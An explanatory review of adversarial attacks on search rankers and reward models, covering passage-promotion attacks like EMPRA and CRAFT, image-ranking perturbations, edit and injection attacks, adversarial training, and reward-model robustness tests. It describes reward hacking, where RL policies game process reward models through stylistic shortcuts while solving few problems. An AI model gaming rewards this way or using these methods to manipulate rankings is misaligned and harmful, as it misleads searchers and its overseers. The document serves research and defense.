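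Bigdeli and colleagues describe the method as independent of any substitute ranker, because the first three steps don't use one. But step 4 needs a ranker to judge relevance, and the result depends heavily on which ranker the attacker has:

| Ranker used in step 4 | Reached top ten, from 51–100 |
|---|---|
| Substitute trained on the target's answers to 6,837 queries | 95.6% |
| Substitute trained on the target's answers to 200 queries | 83.1% |
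| Four publicly available rankers | 74.3% to 85.2% |

The often-quoted figure of "almost 96%" therefore applies to an attacker who can first send the target thousands of queries. For an attacker without that access, the estimate is still high, at between 74% and 85%. Of the four public rankers, the one that performed best on MS MARCO gave the lowest attack success, so a good ranker isn't necessarily a good guide for an attack.

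Bigdeli and colleagues also tested the altered passages on two other cross-encoders. When the best substitute model guided the attack, 92.2% and 89.6% of EMPRA's passages from positions 51 to 100 reached the top ten. When a public ranker guided it, 69.3% and 64.5% did. The passages clearly exploit weaknesses found in more than one model, but all three targets were trained on MS MARCO, so they may share weaknesses that a ranker trained on different data wouldn't have.

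### Whether the passage deserved to rise

An inserted sentence can make a passage more relevant, in which case the ranker is right to move it up. An earlier version of the paper, *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024), illustrates the problem with a query that asks whether anyone can take prenatal vitamins. The original passage, ranked 91st, tells readers to inform their doctor about supplements and explains that pregnant women need more of certain nutrients. It doesn't answer the question. The attacks changed it in very different ways:

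| Attack | What it changed | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Query at the front | Added the question itself | 1 |
| Brittle-BERT | Added a string of broken words, some of them from the query | 1 |
| EMPRA | Added a claim that anyone can take a prenatal vitamin during pregnancy | 1 |
| IDEM | Added a claim that children, not pregnant mothers, cannot take them | 2 |
| GPT-4 rewrite | Reworded the whole passage and worked in a form of the question | 33 |
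| PRADA | Swapped words, such as "purveyor" for "provider" and "metallurgical" for "minerals" | 49 |

EMPRA's sentence nearly answers the question. A person judging relevance might well rate the new passage higher than the old one, so at least part of the rise may be correct. IDEM's sentence also addresses the question, though it is garbled. If either claim is wrong, the passage has become less trustworthy, but not off topic.

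Putting the query at the front of a passage was the crudest attack in the comparison, and it moved 86.9% of the passages ranked 51 to 100 into the top ten. Repeating the query adds no information, so it shouldn't move a passage from 91st to first. The attack's success is therefore the clearest evidence in the comparison of a fault in the ranker. Bigdeli and colleagues point out that a search engine could easily filter out such passages, but a filter would hide the ranker's weakness without fixing it.

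The automatic checks in the 2026 version don't settle whether the passages became more relevant. One check uses a language model to judge whether the original passage still follows logically from the altered one, but a passage can keep all its original content and still become a better answer. EMPRA scores 95.3% on this check because it only adds to the original text. AttChain scores 75.5%, so its rewriting often loses some of the original content. That loss matters to attackers who want to spread a message, because a higher ranking is no use to them if the page loses the message.

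The human judges don't settle the question either. They rated each passage's fluency and whether it seemed natural and trustworthy for the query, but they didn't compare its relevance before and after the edit.

Judgments of naturalness depend on how researchers collect them. In the 2024 version, the judges found 50% of the unaltered passages natural, compared with 59% for EMPRA and 47% for Brittle-BERT's broken strings, and they often disagreed with each other. For the 2026 version, Bigdeli and colleagues trained two judges with written guidelines and a practice quiz. These judges agreed much more often, and they found 75% of the unaltered passages natural, compared with 58% for EMPRA and 16% for Brittle-BERT. The automatic attack results for these methods are the same in both versions. With 32 passages, a difference of a few percentage points is only one or two passages.

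### Attacks that learn from earlier attacks

All of these methods work on one document at a time. Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, instead trained a language model to write promoting sentences. Their system, CRAFT, learns as follows:

1. Retrieve the top-ranked documents for a query and show them to a language model, which writes sentences meant to promote a chosen document.
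2. Insert each sentence at several positions, let the target ranker rerank the results, and record how far the document moves.
3. Have the language model revise the sentences in light of those movements.
4. Fine-tune a language model on the collected examples, then train it further to prefer the sentences that raised documents the most.

After training, CRAFT's model writes its sentence in a single pass without querying the target. Counting only the queries per attacked document would therefore suggest that CRAFT does no searching, when it does all of it during training. A tester comparing CRAFT with other attacks should also count the training queries.

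Bigdeli and colleagues report that CRAFT moved more documents into the top ten and top 50 than earlier attacks did, on MS MARCO and two other standard sets of search queries. They also report that it works against cross-encoders, a reranker built on a large language model, and an embedding-based model, which converts the query and the document into embeddings separately and compares them.

This is a broader test of transfer than EMPRA's, which covered only cross-encoders. But transfer alone doesn't show that very different rankers share a weakness, such as overvaluing any sentence that sounds like the query. The language model that wrote the training examples was given the top-ranked documents, which often contain the answer, so the attack may instead have learned to write sentences that really do make a document more relevant. In that case, every good ranker should move the document up.

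A rule that inserted sentences must not answer the query would help if people checked that the sentences followed it. A tester could also compare CRAFT's sentences with equally fluent, unoptimized sentences on the same topic. If the unoptimized sentences raised documents just as far in the ranking, the result would be evidence about topical text in general, not about the attack.

### When a harmful page outranks helpful ones

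Another way to deal with deserved rises is to test with documents that clearly should not outrank others. *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025) does this with health questions from TREC, a series of search evaluations, for which human assessors have marked documents as helpful or harmful. The researchers showed a language model a few harmful documents, had it write a new one, and measured the share of helpful documents that the new one outranked. If a question has eight helpful documents and the new one ranks below only two of them, it has outranked six of the eight, or 75%.

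Ranking a harmful document above a helpful one counts as a failure even if the harmful document is entirely on topic, so a gain in relevance no longer justifies the higher rank. The count ignores irrelevant documents, so moving a harmful page from 60th to 20th makes no difference unless it passes a helpful one. In the experiments, the generated documents consistently outranked accurate ones on four neural rankers.

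But this measures something different from the synonym tests. The attacker writes a whole document and only has to keep the harmful message, so there is no original whose rank the new document should match. Most rankers also learn to judge relevance and have little way to tell whether a medical claim is true. A failure here might call for a fact-checking step elsewhere in the search engine rather than a more robust ranker. A tester would also need to count how many helpful pages are outranked by ordinary harmful pages to see how much the attack adds. A ranker that ignores accuracy would often put ordinary harmful pages first too.

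### Changing one image in a search

Image rankers are easier to attack with gradients, because pixel values can change by tiny amounts. Zhou and colleagues, whose attack moved handwritten digits up and down a list, worked with models that convert each image into an embedding and rank candidates by their distance from the query image. Write D(q, x) for that distance. For an altered candidate c′ to rank first, it has to be closer to the query than every other candidate x:

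D(q, c′) < D(q, x) for every x

Zhou and colleagues turned each of these inequalities into a penalty and added them up:

loss = sum over x of max(0, D(q, c′) − D(q, x))

A candidate closer than x adds nothing to the total, and one farther away adds the difference in distance. The attacker reduces the total by projected gradient descent. To lower a candidate's rank, the attacker reverses the inequalities. Wu and colleagues adapted the idea to text. A rank moves in whole steps and has no useful gradient, so they also used penalties, each with a small margin.

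The attacker can also alter the query image instead of the candidates. Suppose that embeddings are points on a line, with the query at 0 and five candidates at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. To rank the last candidate first, the attacker has to move either that candidate from 5 to just below 1 or the query from 0 to just above 4.5. Moving the candidate keeps the other four in order, but moving the query reverses the whole list.

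A query attack can also disrupt the rest of the results, and a user would probably notice that they no longer fit the query image. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second term to the attack that keeps some of the original top results near the top. Tests of query attacks should record changes to the rest of the list as well as the target's new position.

The two attacks require different access. A seller can carry out the candidate attack by altering the photo of their own product. The query attack would require them to alter the picture that shoppers search with, for example by publishing a doctored product photo and hoping that people upload it.

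### Changing only the order of a few products

Raising a product to the top may attract attention, and an attacker may not need it. If five similar products already appear in the results, a seller may only want theirs to come before a rival's. In *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (2021), Zhou and several of the same coauthors describe an attack that puts a few chosen candidates into an order the attacker specifies, while disturbing the other results as little as possible. The attacker perturbs the query image. If the desired order is B, A, C, the altered query q′ has to satisfy

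D(q′, B) < D(q′, A) < D(q′, C)

With access to the model, the attacker can turn this chain into penalties as before. A shopping site shows only a list of results, so there the researchers use a score similar to the Kendall tau measure. The score is an average over all pairs of chosen products, where a pair counts +1 if it appears in the desired order and −1 if it appears in the wrong order or either product is missing from the results. For example, eight correct pairs and two incorrect ones give (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The attacker tries small changes to the query image and keeps those that improve the score.

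Rank displacement would barely change if two neighboring products swapped places, because each moves by only one position. A measure of top-ten quality wouldn't change if both products are equally relevant. But the swap may be worth money to the seller whose product moves up, so testers who care about fairness between sellers would need to measure such swaps separately.

The researchers also ran the attack on a major e-commerce platform and changed the order of products there. This shows that the list of results a working service returns can be enough to guide an attack, even when the attacker can't inspect its model. It doesn't show how often a seller could profit, because the attack depends on shoppers using the altered picture.

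### One score from several attacks

Attackers can have many different goals, so a single attack can't measure how robust an image ranker is. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, an extended version of their first paper, Zhou and colleagues propose an empirical robustness score based on a set of attacks on the same model. These include attacks that raise or lower candidates in the ranking by altering either the candidate or the query, and attacks that move an image's embedding as far as possible from its original position. They convert the results to a common scale and average them. A higher score means a more robust model.

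The score averages results across attacks, which makes it harder for a defense to look good by resisting only the attack its designers had in mind. But an average can hide a weakness to one attack. Suppose a ranker scores 95 out of 100 against nine attacks and 5 against a tenth. Its average is 86, although anyone who knows about the tenth attack can manipulate the ranker almost at will. A ranker that scores 80 against all ten has a lower average but no such weakness. AutoAttack avoids this problem by counting an image as robust only if every attack in the set fails.

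The lowest score isn't always a better summary than the average, because the attacks have different goals. An attack that pushes products down may matter little on a site where sellers can alter only their own photos. But adding several weak attacks to the set would raise every model's average. A published score is therefore most useful alongside the results for each attack, so that developers can pick the attacks someone could carry out against their service.

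## One test for retrievers, rerankers and reward models

A search engine usually ranks in two stages. A retriever compares the query's embedding with that of every document in the collection. A reranker then reads the query with each top candidate and reorders the candidates. Both score each text, as a reward model does, so Tamber and colleagues argue that researchers should test all three for inversions, the failure in which a worse text outscores a better one.

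This definition makes it easier to know the right answer after an edit, because the text doesn't have to keep its meaning. If an attacker edits an irrelevant passage until it outranks a relevant one, the ranker is wrong even if the edits turned the passage into gibberish. The tester only has to check that the edits didn't make the passage relevant.

### The models and the texts

Tamber and colleagues trained a retriever with about 110 million parameters, a reranker with 600 million and a reward model with 3 billion. All are small by current standards, which made it practical to repeat the tests on many versions of each.

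The tests of the retriever and the reranker used queries from the 2019 and 2020 TREC evaluations, for which human assessors had graded passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The attack edited three grade-0 passages per query and succeeded on a passage if it ranked first after editing. The retriever ranked each edited passage against all 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO, and the reranker ranked it against 100 passages the retriever had selected. The length of the list matters less than it seems, because in both cases the edited passage only has to beat the top scorer.

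For the reward model, the researchers used RewardBench 2, a benchmark whose prompts mostly come with one good answer and three worse ones. The attacker edits a worse answer until it outscores the good one. The researchers first removed every prompt on which any tested model already preferred a worse answer, then drew 100 of the remaining prompts, which gave them 300 answers to edit.

Because of this filter, every success results from the attack, and every model faces the same prompts. But the prompts it keeps are the easy ones. The 3-billion-parameter reward model scores only 65% on RewardBench 2, so the filter probably removed a large share of the benchmark. In the remaining pairs, the good answer probably wins by a larger margin than usual, so typical prompts would be easier to attack. The selection also depends on which models are in the study, since adding one weak model would remove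 more prompts. The success rates are therefore more useful for comparing these models with each other than with models tested elsewhere.

### Five attacks

Three of the attacks edit the worse text, and two insert new material:

- **Random edits** garble letters and move, drop or repeat words.
- **Gradient-guided swaps**, from a method called HotFlip, replace tokens (words or pieces of words). The attacker uses the model's gradient to estimate which replacement would raise the score most, so this is a white-box attack.
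- **Language-model-guided swaps** use a model trained to fill in blanks, which proposes replacements that fit the surrounding words. The attacker needs only the target's scores.
- **Sentence injection** adds an unrelated sentence, such as an advertisement, to a grade-3 passage or a good answer. The attack succeeds if the score goes up at all.
- **Query injection** adds the query to an irrelevant passage without answering it. The passage has to rank first, and the attack applies only to the retriever and the reranker.

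The editing attacks use beam search, which follows several promising versions of a text at once:

1. Make 16 variants of each version currently in the pool (at the start, just the original).
2. Score all the variants with the target model.
3. Keep the 16 with the highest scores.
4. Repeat until one succeeds or the search has taken 512 steps.

A complete search scores up to 131,072 variants of one text (16 × 16 × 512). The gradient-guided version took about 24 hours per reward model on one high-end GPU.

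One example starts with a passage about trees and a query about whether caffeine is a narcotic. The retriever ranked the passage first after 40 gradient-guided swaps, 113 language-model-guided swaps or 407 random edits. The gradient-guided swaps and the random edits produced nonsense. The language-model-guided version is more readable, but the edits changed its subject to muscles, coffee and rats that crave coffee. It still doesn't answer the query, but an assessor might no longer grade it 0.

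An example for the reward model has a similar problem. The prompt asks for help with producing racial slurs, and the worse answer complies. After 195 language-model-guided swaps, the answer ends by warning that such content is dangerous and illegal. It is still worse than a refusal because its opening steps are intact, but part of the rise in score may be deserved. Tamber and colleagues note that many single swaps may also suit their context. Human checks of success rates are therefore more important for this attack than for the other two editing attacks.

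### What the attacks found

The table gives the success rate for each ordinarily trained model, followed by the rate after a combination of adversarial training methods. The average number of search steps is in parentheses.

| Attack | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 99.7% (63) → 93.5% (163) | 94.2% (122) → 80.8% (273) | 93.3% (98) → 62.7% (276) |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 100% (16) → 100% (24) | 97.9% (62) → 94.5% (151) | 95.3% (94) → 64.7% (272) |
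| Language-model-guided swaps | 100% (34) → 100% (44) | 93.8% (88) → 92.4% (116) | 99.3% (49) → 97.0% (83) |
| Sentence injection | 31.2% → 10.4% | 21.1% → 0.32% | 2.33% → 0.03% |
| Query injection | 4.31% → 1.28% | 3.08% → 0.03% | – |

With this much searching, an attacker can get almost any text past an ordinarily trained model. Rates near 100% are unsurprising because the edited text may drift any distance from the original, so the number of steps is a better measure of how models differ. A step can include more than one edit. One published example needed 4,295 random edits, although the search allows only 512 steps.

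The attacks didn't need access to the gradients. Against the ordinary reward model, swaps guided by a language model succeeded more often than swaps guided by gradients and took about half as many steps.

The lower injection rates can't be compared directly with the editing attacks' success rates, because they appear to be averages over many inserted sentences, while the editing attacks search for the worst case. Sentence injection succeeded 0.02% of the time against the most strongly hardened reward model. With only 100 good answers, the researchers must have tried at least 40 sentences on each to get a rate that low. An attacker would choose the sentence that works best. If the ordinary reward model's 2.33% applied independently to each of 40 sentences, about 61% of the answers would have at least one sentence that raised their score. The real share is probably lower, because successes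 tend to cluster on the same answers, but it could still be many times the published rate.

The loose success criterion for sentence injection, by contrast, can make the problem look larger than it is. The retriever's 31.2% could include many score rises too small to lift the passage above a competitor. A tester could also count the cases in which the altered passage overtakes another passage.

Query injection also seems far weaker here than in the EMPRA comparison, where it moved most passages into the top ten. The tests differ in that these passages were irrelevant to begin with, they had to reach first place, and the query could go anywhere in the text.

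### The same model under a small and a large search

Tamber and colleagues also tested random edits on two retrievers using a smaller search, one retriever with ordinary training and one with strong adversarial training against such edits.

| Search | Most variants scored per text | Ordinary retriever | Hardened retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 steps, 8 versions with 8 variants each | 8,192 | 72.2% | 9.3% |
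| 512 steps, 16 versions with 16 variants each | 131,072 | 99.7% | 78.0% |

Adversarial training seems to prevent 87% of the successful attacks under the small search, but it prevents only 22% under the large one. The hardened retriever withstood more attacks in both tests, so the training did help, but a tester who stopped at 128 steps would have greatly overestimated its protection.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate search effort, because each step adds edits, and a search with four times as many steps can change the text much more. The difference between 9.3% and 78.0% must come partly from trying more variants and partly from allowing more edits. To separate these effects, a tester would fix the number of edits and vary only how many variants the search tries.

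### Protection against one attack often doesn't carry over

The researchers tried five kinds of adversarial training, each at three strengths. Three of the five kinds use the random edits, gradient-guided swaps and injected text from the attacks. The fourth uses projected gradient descent to perturb the numbers that represent the words, and the fifth uses paraphrases. The table gives the reranker's results at medium strength, again with the average number of steps in parentheses.

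| Training | Random edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model-guided swaps | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% |
| Random edits | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 90.7% (115) | 23.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 91.1% (168) | 97.6% (76) | 94.9% (91) | 20.1% |
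| Injected text | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 95.9% (83) | 0.20% |
| Paraphrases | 95.9% (114) | 98.3% (55) | 94.5% (88) | 21.1% |

Training on injected text almost eliminated successful sentence injections but made the reranker slightly easier to attack with edits. Training on random edits more than doubled the number of steps a random-edit attack needed but did nothing to stop injection. A developer who hardened a reranker against one of these attacks and then tested it with only that attack would see a large improvement and miss a weakness that was at least as bad as before.

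The reward model was a partial exception. Training it on injected text raised the average number of steps for random edits from 98 to 163, and for language-model-guided swaps from 49 to 73. Transfer therefore depends on the model as well as the attack, so a result for a reranker may not hold for a reward model.

Combined training, which uses random edits, gradient-guided swaps, projected gradient descent and injected text, gave the broadest protection. Methods aimed at a single attack sometimes did better against that attack. For example, gradient-guided swaps succeeded on 94.5% of texts against the reranker with combined training and on 88.3% against the one trained only on those swaps.

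Language-model-guided swaps are the best available test of the combined models against an unfamiliar attack, because none of the training methods used them. Combined training didn't change the attack's success rate against the retriever, and lowered it by only 1.4 points for the reranker and 2.3 for the reward model, though attackers needed 30% to 71% more steps. This is modest protection against an attack the training hadn't included. The much larger gains were against attacks that resembled the training data.

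### Larger models weren't steadily more robust

Tamber and colleagues tested three publicly available reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family to see whether larger models are more robust. The models' developers trained them on 26 million pairs of answers, apparently without adversarial training.

| Parameters | Random edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model-guided swaps | Sentence injection |
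|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% (198) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% (347) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) | 2.01% |

The middle-sized model, with 3 billion parameters, resisted edits best, and the largest was the most vulnerable to injected sentences, so a developer can't assume a bigger model will be safer. There was only one model of each size, so the differences could partly reflect chance in training, and the results don't establish 3 billion parameters as a good size for robustness. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025) similarly reports that, without explicit safety training, larger language models used as classifiers weren't consistently more robust, although they learned from fewer examples during adversarial training.

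The 3-billion-parameter Skywork model also makes the gains from adversarial training look less impressive. It starts from the same language model as Tamber and colleagues' reward model. Without hardening, it did about as well as their hardened version against random edits and gradient-guided swaps, and better against language-model-guided swaps. More preference data may help as much as adversarial training against some attacks, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the two other Skywork models did much worse.

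### Hardened reward models in reinforcement learning

When developers use a reward model for reinforcement learning, the language model in training (the policy) acts as a natural adversary. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. If the reward model overrates some feature of a text, the policy can learn to produce that feature without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

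Tamber and colleagues trained policies with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters against ordinary and hardened reward models of the same sizes. For each prompt, the policy wrote four answers and learned from how their scores compared. Training also penalized drift from the original model, measured by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to each token. Policies trained with hardened reward models drifted less than those trained with ordinary ones, and the strongest hardening led to the least drift.

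Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, then compared pairs of answers from the 8-billion-parameter policies to 1,774 prompts. It rated each pair in both orders, because such judges can favor the answer that comes first, and used a five-point scale from −2 to 2. At both strengths of hardening and both settings of the KL penalty, the policies trained on hardened reward models won about 46% of comparisons and lost between 39% and 43%. Their average advantage was 0.07 points with the weaker penalty and 0.10 with the stronger one, and both differences were statistically significant.

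The margin is narrow, since policies trained on hardened reward models won 52% to 54% of comparisons, excluding ties. Most of the benefit came from reinforcement learning itself. Policies trained on ordinary reward models already beat the original model by 0.29 and 0.21, while those trained on hardened ones beat it by 0.32 to 0.34.

Something other than less reward hacking might also explain the margin. At medium strength, the hardened 8-billion-parameter reward model was slightly more accurate on unaltered answers than the ordinary one (67.8% against 66.9%), and a more accurate reward model should produce a better policy even if it is no more robust. The high-strength version is better evidence, because its accuracy (67.1%) was almost the same as the ordinary model's and its loss on unaltered data was slightly worse. Its policies still did as well as the medium-strength version's, which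 supports the researchers' view that robustness itself helped.

However, a policy can stay close to the original model simply because it learned less, so less drift doesn't prove less hacking. Comparing policies with equal drift would be fairer. The judge is also a model that rates texts, and it may share some of the reward model's biases, such as scoring a certain style too highly. If so, it would miss the kind of hacking that the test should detect. Human ratings of even a few hundred pairs would have helped. The significance test also accounts for chance differences between prompts but not between training runs, which matters when the advantage is this small.

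### Natural error and boundary error

In text scoring, Tamber and colleagues found no general loss of accuracy like the one seen in robust image classifiers. Combined training raised the average NDCG over the first ten results, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker. The accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter reward model fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%.

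Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, describe a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in rankers. They split a ranker's errors into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of documents that the ranker puts in the wrong position before any attack. The boundary error is the share that the ranker puts in the right position but an attacker can raise by at least one place with a permitted edit. Suppose a ranker orders ten documents and puts two in the wrong position, and an attacker can raise three of the other eight. The natural error is 0.2, the boundary error is 0.3, and the robust error is their sum, 0.5.

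To train a ranker to reduce the boundary error directly, developers would need to know the correct position of every document, and they rarely do. Liu and colleagues therefore prove an upper bound that doesn't depend on it:

boundary error ≤ share of documents whose position a permitted edit can change

The right-hand side can't be smaller than the boundary error, because the boundary error counts only documents that an edit can move, and the right-hand side counts all such documents. If an attacker can also raise one of the two misplaced documents in the example, the right-hand side is 0.4. It then exceeds the boundary error by 0.1, which is less than the natural error of 0.2. As long as every document that can move can move upward, the excess consists only of misplaced documents, so it is never larger than the natural error.

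Developers can reduce the right-hand side without relevance labels by training the ranker to keep the same order when someone edits the documents. Liu and colleagues do this with a weighted sum of two losses:

total loss = λ × (loss on labeled, unaltered data) + (1 − λ) × (difference between the rankings before and after the attack)

A λ near 1 puts almost all the weight on ordinary accuracy, and a λ near 0 puts it on keeping the order stable. The experiments included several ways of measuring the difference between rankings, two of which, ListNet and ListMLE, treat the whole order as one outcome.

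### Whether the two results conflict

The equation divides documents into three groups: those in the wrong place, those in the right place that an attacker can raise, and those in the right place that are safe. A ranker that ordered every document correctly and kept that order under every permitted edit would have neither kind of error, so the equation doesn't imply that accuracy and robustness have to conflict.

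The two parts can still move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer corrects the two misplaced documents in the example, but an attacker can raise them from their new positions. The natural error falls from 0.2 to 0, the boundary error rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and the robust error stays the same. An accurate ranker can therefore be fragile, but this doesn't show that making the ranker robust has to reduce its accuracy.

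The evidence for a drawback comes from experiments in which Liu and colleagues attacked nine passages for each of 1,000 MS MARCO queries. They used PRADA, the synonym attack by Wu and colleagues, with up to 20 word changes per passage, and counted any rise in rank as a success. The table gives the results for a ranker built on BERT. Mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, so it is 1 if a relevant passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. These figures count only the first ten positions.

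| Training | Mean reciprocal rank, clean | Mean reciprocal rank, attacked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3831 | 0.3225 | 92.1% |
| Random synonym swaps added | 0.3705 | 0.3315 | 63.2% |
| Adversarial examples added | 0.3743 | 0.3451 | 55.1% |
| New loss, ListNet version | 0.3892 | 0.3728 | 36.1% |
| New loss, ListMLE version | 0.3910 | 0.3705 | 38.3% |

Simply adding adversarial examples to the training data made the ranker more robust but about 2% worse on clean data. Training with the new loss function made it even more robust and about 2% better on clean data. Two other neural rankers showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues found that only the first method lowered accuracy, so their results agree with those of Tamber and colleagues that robustness can improve without making a model less accurate.

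Both studies also found that pushing for more robustness eventually lowers performance. When Liu and colleagues set λ too low, accuracy fell noticeably while robustness barely improved. Tamber and colleagues' strongest training against gradient-guided swaps lowered the retriever's average NDCG across twelve sets of queries from 57.0 to 56.3. Their strongest training with projected gradient descent raised that average to 57.3, even though the score on one set, Natural Questions, which contains real Google queries, dropped from 51.6 to 42.5.

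The two positions are compatible if ordinary training leaves room to improve both accuracy and robustness. A developer can then improve both at first, perhaps because the altered texts act as useful extra training data, and has to choose between them only later. That would explain why adversarial training can appear either to reduce accuracy or to add robustness without reducing it, depending on the training method and how much robustness the developer seeks.

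The robustness these models gained without losing accuracy may be limited to certain attacks. Liu and colleagues tested their ranker only with the kind of attack they had used in training, a limit they acknowledge. Protection against edits carries over poorly to injected text, so their result may not extend to inserted sentences. In the study by Tamber and colleagues, the combined reranker nearly eliminated successful sentence injections and became slightly more accurate, but language-model-guided swaps still succeeded against it 92.4% of the time. Neither study shows whether a model could be trained to stop those swaps as well without losing accuracy.

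## Testing reward models and automatic graders

A rare error in a reward model can do more harm than its frequency suggests, because developers use the scores to search for answers. Suppose a reward model gives a very high score to a kind of bad answer that a language model writes once in 1,000 tries. A test on 100 random answers has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. But developers often have a language model write, say, 64 answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. The bad answer would then appear, and win, on about 6% of prompts. Reward hacking during reinforcement learning can make the problem much worse.

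In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used process reward models, which score the steps of a solution as well as its result, to train policies on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The policies earned rewards above 0.9, close to the maximum, while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. The researchers attribute 43% of the gain in reward to stylistic shortcuts.

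One way to test a reward model's robustness is to run reinforcement learning against it until the answers get worse. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call this the only reliable test known before their own work. But it takes a lot of compute, and people have to judge whether the answers have become worse, so small declines are easy to miss. Researchers have since designed several more direct tests.

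### Rewriting existing answers

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) modifies RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. It alters the text in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some changes use fixed templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases, or a translation into Spanish and back. The rest each apply to a single subject, such as shortening variable names in code.

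The test checks the order of the two answers instead of their scores, because a lower score might be correct. For example, putting an answer in quotation marks makes its style slightly worse. But if both answers are put in quotation marks, the better one should still score higher. Wu and colleagues therefore measured accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer scores higher, and reported how many percentage points it fell.

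One study tested ten leading reward models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. Accuracy fell substantially across models and types of change to the text, in some cases below 50%, which is worse than guessing. Among the seven models that score one answer at a time, the one most accurate on the original text lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

The mathematics questions also revealed a flaw in RewardBench. Their correct solutions all present the final result in one format and their wrong solutions all use another, so a reward model can do well by recognizing the format. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%.

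They also trained a more robust model by penalizing differences between the scores of an answer y and its paraphrase y′. If s is the score people gave the answer, the loss is

(f(x, y) − s)² + α(f(x, y) − f(x, y′))²

where x is the prompt and α, which they set to 10, controls the weight of the penalty. The table compares this model with an ordinarily trained one.

| Prompts | Ordinary, original text | Ordinary, altered text | With penalty, original text | With penalty, altered text |
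|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The drop in accuracy is smaller with the penalty in every row, but for safety prompts this is misleading. Accuracy on the altered text fell by 2.2 points, and the drop shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points only because accuracy on the original text fell even more. In the other three rows, accuracy on the altered text improved by 3.2 to 4.3 points.

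A drop in accuracy can also understate how many verdicts changed, because some changes cancel out. If an alteration to 100 pairs turns 15 correct verdicts wrong and 5 wrong verdicts right, accuracy falls by 10 points even though 20 verdicts changed. To measure how stable the verdicts are, a tester should count both kinds of change.

Wu and colleagues found that training on paraphrases also helped with very different changes, including typos and added text. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, paraphrase training did not protect a reranker against attacks that searched for harmful edits. The two studies used different models and different kinds of tests. Wu and colleagues wrote their changes without looking at any particular model, and they expect changes aimed at one model to cause larger drops.

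### Letting the reward model guide the search

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model's own scores to find its errors. Their method, REFORM, looks for good answers that score too low and bad answers that score too high. To find overrated bad answers, it works as follows:

1. Train a language model on human preferences with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write the kind of answer people reject.
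2. At each point in an answer, list the tokens this model considers most likely to come next.
3. Add each candidate to the answer so far, and choose the one with the highest value of reward + α × log(probability). The second term keeps the text fluent.
4. Keep the finished answer if it outscores the good answer to the same prompt.

The search for underrated good answers starts from a language model trained on the correct labels and looks for low rewards. In both cases, the reward model scores unfinished answers but was trained on complete ones, so its guidance is only approximate.

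Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two datasets of human preferences about helpful and harmful answers, Anthropic HH and PKU BeaverTails, with a reward model built on Mistral 7B. REFORM found underrated good answers more effectively than random edits or a language model told which attributes to change. It had no clear advantage in finding overrated bad answers. They used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, not people, to check whether the good answers were still good and the bad ones still bad. A model trained on reversed labels can still write a decent answer, so some scores that look like errors may be correct.

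The researchers then added the reward model's failures to the training data. They chose the 5% of training pairs that the model ranked most confidently and generated new versions of both answers. The training sets grew by 10%, which is exactly two answers per chosen pair, so either every search for a failure succeeded or the totals include answers that should have been filtered out.

They tested the retrained models, including one built on Qwen 2.5 14B, with answers that were padded, misspelled, repetitive or partly in capitals. The result is a percentage drop in win rate, where the win rate is the share of pairs in which the better answer scores higher:

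percentage drop = 100 × (win rate before − win rate after) / win rate before

On average, the drop was smaller with REFORM than with ordinary training or with RRM, an existing method that made the training set eight times as large, but capital letters were an exception. The clean win rate fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic HH (three of 512 pairs) and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails (nine of 512).

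These percentages aren't comparable with the percentage points in reWordBench. They also make a weak model's losses look small. A model that falls from 63% to 50% can no longer tell good answers from bad, but its percentage drop is only 21%, compared with 47% for a model that falls from 95% to 50%.

### Training a policy to write bad answers that score well

Bukharin and colleagues instead trained a policy to write complete answers that fool a reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, the target and a second one that serves as a rough check on quality. The policy's reward is

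R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise

R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the second model's. T is the average score the target gives to ordinary answers to that prompt, and C is a constant large enough that missing the threshold T is always worse than passing it.

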